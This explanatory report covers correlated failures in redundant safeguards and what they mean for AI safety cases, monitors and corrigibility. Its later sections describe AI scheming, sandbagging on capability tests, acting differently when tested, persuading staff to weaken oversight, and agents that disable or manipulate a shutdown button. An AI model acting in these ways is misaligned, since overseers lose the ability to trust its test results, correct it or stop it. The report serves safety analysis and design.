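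Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those inputs. Version 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs, yet it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the programs' individual failure rates.

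Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

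*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that some joint failures came from mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of two programs that happened to cause failures on the same inputs. A reviewer comparing the two programs could therefore find no common mistake and wrongly conclude that they would fail independently.

### The dispute over the experiment

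Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, by Knight and Leveson, quotes their objections. The critics said the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also cited UCLA's own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults that developers removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

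Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed for a statistical test. The average failure rate of Knight and Leveson's programs, 0.0007, was also much lower than in the earlier UCLA experiment that reported a failure rate. One of the critics, John Kelly, later worked on a NASA study with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs that also rejected independence.

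The critics seem to have had little evidence on the question the experiment tested, though they may still have been right that a better development process would reduce shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered that testing this would require a controlled comparison of development methods, which nobody had run. Their own result came from one application and from programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they did not claim that it would hold for others.

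Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. One of the critics, Mark Joseph, argued that if a majority of programs fail but give *different* wrong answers, the voting mechanism will detect the disagreement and the system will not act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe way to stop. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if they disagreed, the signals turned red, which is a safe outcome for a railway. An anti-missile system has no comparably safe response when its programs disagree about whether to fire.

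The extra programs still improved reliability. Across groups of three, a majority failed on about 0.00004 of inputs, roughly 17 times less often than a single average program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. The experiment therefore supports using backups, although people usually cite it only as evidence against multiplying their failure rates.

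### Why separate work fails on the same occasions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. A *demand* is an occasion on which a safeguard has to work, and the safeguard's *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it does not. In their model, some demands can be harder than others for every safeguard.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on demand x. It is random because different programmers could have written many different programs to the same specification. Suppose that two teams work in complete isolation, so that on any particular demand their failures are independent. The chance that both programs fail on demand x is then θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

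probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result of assuming independence and multiplying the average failure rates. The second is a variance that measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread across demands. Since a variance cannot be negative, two programs in this model never do better on average than they would if their failures were independent. They do equally well only if all demands are equally hard.

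Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each of two programs independently fails on one in ten of those and never on the rest. Both programs face the same hard demands, so they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. Each program's overall failure rate is one in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates would wrongly give one in a million.

The second program cuts the failure rate only tenfold, not a thousandfold as it first appeared, because it is needed only on hard demands. A third program would cut the rate another tenfold. If every program always failed on the same 0.1% of demands, extra programs would not help, just as extra checks do not help against unsafe systems that pass them all.

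The formula fits the results for the 27 programs. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the mean failure rate accounts for only about 0.5 of those 13, and the variance in difficulty accounts for the rest.

The model already assumes that the teams never communicate, so keeping them further apart cannot remove the second term. To do better, they have to find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes

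probability that both fail = (mean of θ for method A × mean of θ for method B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods. If demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. A camera that fails in darkness and a microphone that fails in noise could be such a pair in a place where nights are quiet.

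Getting that far is difficult, though. In the example above, suppose that each method finds 1% of demands hard, and that half of the demands hard for one are also hard for the other. Both then fail on one demand in 20,000, which is only twice as good as using the same method twice. The overlap must fall to 1% to match independent methods, and below 1% to beat them. With no overlap, the two methods would never fail together. Any reduction in overlap makes the pair safer, but even a large one can leave it far short of the figure that simple multiplication gives.

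### Estimating the shared part

Engineers rarely know which demands are hard, so they often use a simpler calculation. The *beta factor*, written β, is the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channels, where a channel is one of several safeguards working in parallel. If each of two channels fails with probability Q, then

probability that both fail = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two channels each fail one time in 100 and a tenth of those failures are shared, the shared failures add 0.001 to the probability that both fail. The other failures coincide only by chance, which adds 0.009², or 0.000081. Both channels therefore fail about one time in 900, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

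Shared failures account for nearly all of the combined failure rate, so reducing them helps most. Adding a third channel that shares the same failures would lower the rate only to about one in 1,000. Keeping two channels and halving β to 0.05 would lower it to about one in 1,700. A developer with a limited budget might do better to move one channel to another building, or use a different supplier for it, than to buy a third.

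The calculation is useful but rough. Engineers estimate β from operating records of similar equipment, or from checklists that score features such as physical separation, so the formula's most important number may rest largely on judgement. A single β can also be misleading because pairs differ. For the 27 programs, the average pair had a β of about 2%, but version 20 had a β of 100% as a backup for version 8.

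Under the formula, making each channel ten times more reliable also makes shared failures ten times rarer, but only if β stays the same. If engineers mainly remove faults that affect only one channel, shared faults become a larger part of what remains, and β rises. Something like this may have happened to the programs Knight and Leveson studied. About half of the faults they found involved more than one program, and one of their explanations was that compilers and testing remove unique faults more readily than common ones.

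Engineers can test two channels together and count their joint failures if the failure rates are moderate. For the low rates that aircraft and similar systems need, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also find the theoretical arguments too weak for anyone to take independence as given. An engineer who multiplies two failure rates of one in 10,000 to claim a joint rate of one in 100 million is therefore relying on an assumption that no one can confirm at that rate.

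### A layer that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate in one situation, which Littlewood and Rushby describe in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). The first channel is an ordinary complex system with a known probability of failure on demand. The second is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no faults that could make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

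Engineers describe the second channel by the probability that it is *not* perfect, instead of by its failure rate. The bound is

probability that both fail ≤ (failure rate of first channel) × (probability that second channel is imperfect)

Suppose the first channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the second has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The system then fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

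This multiplication avoids the problem that arose with the 27 programs. A program's failures vary from demand to demand, so they can cluster on the same demands as another program's, but whether a channel is perfect does not vary. If the second channel is perfect, it works on every demand, including those that are hard for the first channel. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the first channel does. The engineers are uncertain which kind of channel they have built, but the answer does not depend on how difficult a particular demand is.

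If engineers know only that the second channel fails one time in 100, it might fail on every demand where the first channel fails. Without further evidence, they could claim only that the pair fails no more than one time in 1,000, which is no better than the first channel alone. Both this second channel and the previous one could be called "99% reliable", but engineers can multiply the two channels' figures only in the previous case.

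The bound depends on several assumptions:

- "Perfect" means that the channel never fails to do what safety requires. A program that matches its specification exactly is not perfect in this sense if the specification is wrong.
- The bound concerns faults of design. A simple channel can still lose power or wear out, and engineers have to account for that separately.
- The two numbers must be known, or the assessor's doubts about them must be unrelated. If one misunderstanding could spoil both channels, the doubts are linked. Even a one in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake that makes both channels useless would raise the bound in the example from one in 100,000 to about one in 9,000.

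The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because the same people often write the requirements for both channels. Common-cause failures then come from the engineers' misunderstanding of the hazard rather than from the machinery, which makes them harder to measure.

Testing alone cannot make engineers 99% sure that a channel is perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To show by testing alone that it fails no more than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for about 115,000 years. Instead, they need to examine how it works and show that it contains few or no faults, then use testing as supporting evidence. This is feasible for a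 small system with a narrow job, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider it currently infeasible for machine learning.

### Guards for systems that nobody fully understands

Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting as little trust as possible in an AI component and surrounding it with *guards*, separate components that monitor it and intervene if it is about to do something unsafe. In their clearest example, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain volume of airspace, known as a geofence. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and conventional guidance takes over if it is about to leave the geofence. The guard does not need to determine why the AI is heading for the boundary, so it can be much simpler than the system it guards.

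The geofence is a good safeguard because the dangerous condition is easy to state and measure. It adds no protection against harms inside the fence, so the case for it depends on having chosen the right airspace.

Cars have no such convenient boundary. A monitor needs the positions of the road, pedestrians and other vehicles to judge whether a manoeuvre is safe, and many proposed driving monitors get this information from the main system's own perception software. Even if such a monitor checks the car's intended path correctly, it will approve a path straight through a pedestrian that the perception software has missed. It therefore adds no protection against perception errors.

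Giving the monitor separate sensors or separate perception software would probably help. It might, for example, detect objects without classifying them and keep the car well away from all of them. But Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that the two perception systems fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such a scene, which is a real-life example of Eckhardt and Lee's hard demands.

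Combining several sources of information can also create new failures. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had redundant sensors (cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light), and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never correctly predicted her path.

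Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements of AI systems and guards. Their assessments depend mostly on where the guard gets its picture of the surroundings:

| Source of the guard's picture | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| Its own conventional sensing, without AI | Yes, for the hazards that the guard covers |
| The main system's AI perception | No |
| A second, different AI perception system | No |
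| A single picture that combines different AI perception systems | Weakly |
| The combined picture, with a separate conventional backup | Yes, for the hazards that the backup covers, with fewer emergency interventions |

The last arrangement resembles how many nuclear plants protect their reactors. A control system runs the plant. If conditions drift too far, a limitation system brings them back while the reactor keeps operating. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Engineers build all three carefully, but only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target.

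The limitation system adds little to the assurance of safety, because nobody can show that it fails independently of the control system. It is still useful because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. If it handled nine of every ten disturbances that the control system could not, the shutdown system would have to act only a tenth as often. The remaining disturbances would tend to be the difficult ones, so an ordinary shutdown system might fail on them more often than its average record suggests. A perfect shutdown system would handle them all, which is why the last layer should have the strongest evidence behind it.

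A self-driving car could use the same structure, with an AI driver, an AI monitor and a simple emergency brake. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the brake would be crude. It can respond to an obstacle directly ahead, but accidents take many other forms. A study of 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers sorted them into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A brake sensitive enough to catch more hazards would also stop the car unnecessarily more often, which can itself be dangerous.

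Engineers must therefore choose between a guard they can assure but that covers few hazards, and one that covers more but shares the weaknesses of the system it guards. Sometimes they can avoid this choice by changing the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an autonomous shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing a road with cars and pedestrians. The bus would then not need sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings, and a simple guard could protect it.

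## How do safety cases give credit for a partial safeguard?

An emergency brake that prevents only some collisions is worth having, but someone has to decide how far to rely on it. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out that decision in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, health care and high-rise building have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their AI safety policies.

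Engineers *take credit* for a safeguard when their safety argument relies on it. They can also install a safeguard without taking credit for it. For example, the limitation system in a nuclear plant prevents many emergency shutdowns but doesn't count towards the safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of how much credit engineers take for an AI component. At one end, they take no credit for the AI's training or good behaviour, so the safety case has to rely entirely on the guards around it. At the other end, they take full credit for the AI and have to show that it deserves this.

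### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack". *Evidence* is a record that establishes facts, such as test results. An *argument* is the rule that connects them, which explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim.

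Suppose a company argues that an AI agent will not seriously damage the company's computer systems because its operators can switch the agent off. The off switch alone doesn't establish this, because the operators might not notice the damage, the damage might take only seconds, or the agent might leave behind harmful code that keeps running without it. The company has to add a subclaim for each gap: that a monitor will detect the damage, that the operators can act before it becomes serious, and that they can find and remove anything the agent leaves behind. If these subclaims and the one about the off switch are *jointly sufficient*, meaning that the larger claim must be true whenever all of them are, the off switch gets credit as part of the argument. If a gap remains, the company can't close it with better evidence about the switch.

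Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case that contains a step like this. It concerns RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people, and which wants an AI coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. One part of the case claims that the company's checks will prevent or catch harmful code before it joins the product. Four properties support that claim:

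- Coverage: every piece of code corresponds to an approved requirement or change request, and the system blocks anything that doesn't.
- Independence: the tools and human reviewers do not all miss the same faults.
- Composition: the company can detect harm that the agent assembles from several innocent-looking changes.
- Response: once the company confirms that the agent is sabotaging its work, it can suspend the agent and withdraw the agent's code.

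The last property is an off switch with somewhat broader reach. It would be nearly useless alone because the company would have no reason to use it. It gets credit because the other three properties are meant to find the problem that triggers its use. According to Barrett and colleagues, the four are jointly sufficient if each meets its own target and no two share a way of failing.

The RobotCorp case divides up the risk as well as the argument. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, where any death or a loss above $10 million is unacceptable. The draft allows 1 in 20,000 for harm from human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers or operators did not intend. These shares add up to the total risk of 1 in 10,000 if every possible accident belongs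 to exactly one category. Barrett and colleagues had not yet tried that rule on mixed cases, such as a malicious employee helped by a scheming agent. They also had not divided the share for scheming between harm done through the robots' software and harm done directly to the company's own systems, and the draft currently assigns all of it to the software.

### Doubts that somebody has to answer

A *defeater* is a specific reason for doubting a step in a safety case. Swartz's students found a defeater for the claim that White's five conditions were jointly sufficient when they pointed out that a deaf listener would not hear the Walkman. Nobody can prove that a list of subclaims for a complicated system is complete, so much of the confidence in its completeness has to come from a determined search for defeaters.

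RobotCorp's off switch has an obvious defeater: harmful code discovered only after it has joined the product stays there until the quarantine takes effect. The company could run drills to measure and shorten this delay. It could also narrow its claim, for example by keeping new software off the robots for a month. Otherwise the defeater remains a risk that someone has to assess and openly accept.

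Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* method makes the search for defeaters, which are reasons a safety case might be wrong, a formal part of the work. Its users check that the top claim would follow if all the steps were true, and that each step has enough support for a reasonable person to accept it. They also look for defeaters, then assess the doubts that are left. The goal is *indefeasible* confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They judge evidence by whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio.

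Barrett and colleagues applied the method to their own draft and listed 18 defeaters. They rated the defeater against the claim that the four properties are "jointly sufficient" as high in severity, because nobody had shown that the properties have no shared way of failing. They rated another defeater, that they had not derived the target of 1 in 10,000 from anything, as only moderate. That seems lenient, because a safeguard can be necessary for a stated level of assurance only if there is a reason for choosing that level, and every smaller allowance in the case comes from dividing up this target.

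### Which layers count

The process industries, which include oil refineries and chemical plants, have a stricter way to decide how much credit a safeguard gets. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, set it out in a 2001 book, *Layer of Protection Analysis*. Analysts take one accident scenario at a time, from the fault that starts it to the harm at the end. A safeguard counts as an *independent protection layer* only if it passes three tests:

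- It must be effective, so that it would prevent the harm if it worked as designed.
- It must be independent of the fault that started the scenario and of every other layer that the analysts have already counted.
- It must be auditable, so that inspectors can confirm how often it fails.

A safeguard that doesn't meet all three can stay in the plant, but the analysts give it no credit. They then multiply the frequency of the starting fault by each credited layer's probability of failure on demand.

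A tank's filling control might fail once in ten years. An alarm warns an operator to stop the flow, an automatic valve closes if the level gets too high, and a wall around the tank contains any spill. Each of these three safeguards fails one time in ten. If all three count as separate layers, the expected frequency of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 per year, or once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm and the valve use the same level sensor, they count as one layer, and the expected frequency rises to once in 1,000 years.

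Counting the pair as one layer is deliberately conservative. Suppose that half of each device's failures come from the sensor. By the beta-factor formula, both fail together about 5% of the time, so an accident happens roughly once in 1,900 years. Counting them as one layer overstates this risk by a factor of two, while counting them as two understates it by a factor of five. With the one-layer rule, analysts don't have to know how many failures the sensor causes, and they can be fairly sure that any error overstates the risk.

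The same counting rules would shorten most lists of AI safeguards. Tests before release would not count as layers, and a monitor and the off switch it relies on would count as one layer. Auditability is probably the hardest requirement for AI to meet. A refinery can test a valve every year and expect it to behave the same way during an accident, but an AI system that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

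### Two lines of support for one claim

Three separate arguments support RobotCorp's case against sabotage through the robots' software: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, the company's checks will catch harmful code, and physical limits on the robots will prevent injuries even if bad code gets through. Each argument is included partly in case another is wrong. Together they resemble layers of protection, except that they guard against errors in reasoning instead of equipment failures.

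Bloomfield and Littlewood's *Multi-legged arguments* (2003) analyses safety arguments that have two or more lines of support. Each line depends on assumptions that may be false. If two lines depend on the same doubtful assumption, the second may add nothing.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a probability model of a safety system with two lines of evidence, one from testing the system and one from verifying its design. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second line cut the doubt to a third of what it was with the first alone. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the tenfold reduction an engineer would get by multiplying two 10% doubts.

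They also found cases in which an entirely favourable second line lowers confidence. In one example, engineers have checked a program thoroughly against its specification and are 90% confident that the specification is right. If it is, they expect the program to fail on about one demand in 5,000, well within the required one in 1,000. If the specification is wrong, the program will not meet the requirement.

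The engineers then run 5,000 tests and see no failures, but they took the expected answers from the same specification. If the specification is right, a clean result has only a 37% chance, because even a program this good would usually fail at least once. If it is wrong, we assume the tests repeat the program's mistakes and never report a failure. By Bayes' rule, the clean result lowers the engineers' confidence in the specification from 90% to 77%. In this simple model, one reported failure would have raised their confidence, because it would have shown that the tests could detect failures.

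Gunn and colleagues found the same effect in unanimous identity parades, where a biased parade played the role that the shared specification plays here. Littlewood and Wright took no position on how often the effect arises when experts judge real systems. In the example, though, it is fairly clear that the engineers should get their expected answers from somewhere other than the specification they are worried about.

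### Requiring layers or calculating them

A regulator who finds it this hard to work out how much another argument or layer adds might simply require several. American nuclear engineers debated this approach in the late 1990s, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was giving calculated risk a larger role in its rules. *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation* (Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1999) described two schools of thought.

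*Structuralists* want layers of protection as a matter of principle. For each barrier, they ask what would happen if it failed, and they want another safeguard behind it even if it is calculated to be very reliable. *Rationalists* start with a numerical target, such as a maximum frequency of damage to the reactor core, and calculate whether the plant meets it. They then add protection to compensate for uncertainties and gaps in the calculation.

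The structuralist approach has no clear stopping point, because one can ask the same question about each new barrier. It can also lead a plant to spend money on a fourth layer against one accident while neglecting another. The rationalist approach can show when protection is adequate and which improvement would help most. But it requires analysts to estimate how much their own analysis has missed, and the planners at Fukushima would not have estimated this well. Sorensen and colleagues discussed a compromise in which the structuralist approach governs the overall design, so that every plant must have both prevention and containment, while calculated risk determines how much protection engineers provide within each.

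AI developers have few of the failure rates that a rationalist would need. They can still ask the structuralist's question about each safeguard, but the answer will not give them a number for a safety case's top-level claim. If they adopted the compromise now, they would rely mostly on its structuralist half.

### A case built on inability

An *inability argument* avoids much of this calculation. It is the claim that a system lacks a capability it would need to cause the harm. Unlike meeting a necessary condition for safety, showing that this capability is absent is enough to rule out the harm.

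In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, when the company uses it internally. They argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had two capabilities. The first is *stealth*, the ability to act without overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is at least basic *situational awareness*, which includes knowing what the model is and how people oversee it, using those facts, and seeking out more of them. They then used tests to argue that the model lacks stealth or situational awareness. If severe harm requires both, the case succeeds even if the model has one of them.

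Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. The reviewers commended Google DeepMind for publishing the case and noted that Phuong and colleagues had identified many of its defeaters themselves. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or meant it as research. They judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms would matter less for a research paper.

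The reviewers' most important criticism is that the two capabilities may not be necessary. A model with little situational awareness could get the information it needs from its instructions, or dangerous access from an employee who grants it too many permissions. A model with little stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. The surrounding software might also turn a series of harmless-looking actions into a harmful one, even if the model isn't especially good at hiding anything. The reviewers therefore recommended arguing that the model lacks both capabilities. That is harder for the company to show, but the conclusion would depend less on either one being necessary.

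The required level of stealth is based on an analogy with human employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

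The CrowdStrike example is strong evidence that people under ordinary oversight can do severe damage without stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker because its loss was well below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as a threshold for severe harm. Neither accident involved scheming, so they count more against the case's headline claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, than against Phuong and colleagues' narrower argument about scheming.

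### What the tests can support

Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness require the model to realise that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could fail any of them by using its tools clumsily. Nearly all the tests take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks in a system with a memory.

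The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative, including one in which the model has to do something forbidden and then hide the evidence. Two others were weak evidence that the model can act stealthily. In one of these, which tests sabotage of a person's decision, models swayed the decision undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. Overall, the reviewers judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model does badly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim the safety case needs, which is that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

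Barrett and colleagues added another defeater when they borrowed the argument for RobotCorp. The claims about stealth and situational awareness both rely on giving the model substitute tasks and treating failure as a sign of inability. If the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, both claims could be wrong.

Suppose each inability claim has a 10% chance of being false. If half of that chance comes from possible flaws in the method the claims share, the chance that the model has both capabilities is about 5%, instead of the 1% it would be if the doubts were unrelated. Testing more tasks of the same type would not reduce this shared doubt, so Phuong and colleagues would need another kind of evidence, perhaps from the model's internal workings.

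Credit for the inability argument is also limited because it assumes good oversight inside Google. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that it is really an argument about control. RobotCorp would get the model without Google's overseers, and it cares about losses of $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold in the review. For these reasons, and because of the unresolved defeaters, Barrett and colleagues made the safety case rely mainly on code checks and physical limits. They kept the inability argument as extra support but expect to remove it from any later version.

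They also doubt that inability arguments will work for much longer on the most capable systems. They point to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. Developers are also trying to build some of these capabilities, because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful. A developer who relies on inability should therefore specify in advance which results would invalidate the argument. Phuong and colleagues limited their argument to the model's immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable criteria.

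### Does writing a safety case improve judgement?

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished model, and the argument is that the model is safe because tests have not found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft maker would never argue this way. It would rely on design decisions that reduce the chance of harm and treat tests as one part of the evidence.

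They also found gaps in how AI researchers build arguments. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Without that argument, a reader can't tell what the evidence leaves out. The same gap appears when a company presents a working off switch as proof of safety.

Feakins and colleagues propose an alternative that lets developers take credit for a partial safeguard. Developers identify a hazard, remove it if they can, reduce it if they can't, and record what remains for a named person or body to accept. For example, the paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, on a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer can take credit for that reduction, but someone has to take responsibility for the scheming that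 remains. The paper's example safety case covers only two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, so it shows how to organise an argument but does not establish that any system is safe.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, applies the idea to training, the earlier stage that Feakins and colleagues thought researchers had neglected. Training adds a difficulty because the model keeps changing while the safety case is in force, so test results from a week ago may no longer justify much credit.

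Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases harm people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. People who have to argue that a system is safe have a reason to look for support and explain away doubts, especially if a release depends on their case.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's complaint applies to what their field calls "paper safety", in which a company writes a document to justify a decision it has already made. Their description of good practice is fair, but companies still have an incentive to write such documents, and the industries that invented safety cases have produced bad ones too.

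The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that people outside the company try to show that the system is not safe to deploy. They also wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the original does not justify its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues would also test the people who make the decision. A manager might have to defend the case without help from an AI, or predict how the conclusion would change if one piece of evidence were wrong. They designed such tests for RobotCorp but have not yet tried them, so it is not yet known whether managers who pass make better decisions.

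## Which necessary conditions have been proposed for AGI, and what does each leave open?

The off switch in the RobotCorp case counted as useful because the company would know from other safeguards when to use it. But an AGI might realise that it cannot achieve its aims once it is switched off, and try to prevent the shutdown. Many researchers therefore think that a safe AGI must accept being stopped or changed. Others have proposed that it must never cross certain red lines, that it must come with a mathematical proof of safety, that people must be able to read its reasoning, or that it must combine good judgement with the right values.

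### Accepting shutdown and correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system lets them alter it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety measures, or at least reports that they have broken, and it builds only systems that are also corrigible.

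Most goals give a system reasons to do the opposite. In the standard model, an agent picks the action with the highest expected *utility*, a number that measures how well an outcome meets its goals. An agent that has stopped running can do little for its goals, so it usually expects more utility if it keeps running, whatever the goals are. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would lead an agent to:

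- shut down when someone presses its shutdown button
- have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button
- have no incentive to get the button pressed
- make sure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

One proposed necessary condition is corrigibility, meaning that an AGI accepts correction and shutdown. Its proponents thought that failing to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to give up on a project. Corrigibility isn't strictly necessary for safety, because an AGI with exactly the right goals would be safe even if nobody could stop it. But it is necessary for a high level of assurance, because developers are unlikely to get the goals right the first time. Monitors and human reviewers also rely on both corrigibility and the off switch.

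### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

One much-studied design is meant to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues describe it with a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again.

The simplest shutdown-button design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a separate utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and there is an even chance that someone presses the button. The agent then expects a utility of 6. If it can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it expects 9, so it disables the button. If shutting down is instead worth 20, the agent gains by getting the button pressed. If it cannot reach the button itself, it may do something alarming so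 that the programmers press it.

Setting both values to 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it won a lottery, for example, it would again have more to gain from staying on. The next step is therefore to add a correction to the shutdown utility, calculated separately for each action that the agent might take first:

correction = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

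The agent now expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, it expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables the button, because disabling it lowers the agent's utility by 1 and no longer brings any benefit. If someone presses the button, the correction is already set, so shutting down is still the agent's best action.

Soares and colleagues showed that this design still fails. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. If making the machines obey shutdown commands takes even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it, because the correction makes up for any utility it would lose after a shutdown.

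The agent may also press its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it plans as if nobody will press the button. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10. With higher stakes, the agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they fail.

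Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for a capable system. If the system is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but making the site safe first might require part of the system to keep running for days.

### Later designs

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) applies a similar correction to an agent whose goals people can update through an input terminal. When they change its goals, the agent receives exactly enough utility to compensate for the change, so it has much less reason to influence those people.

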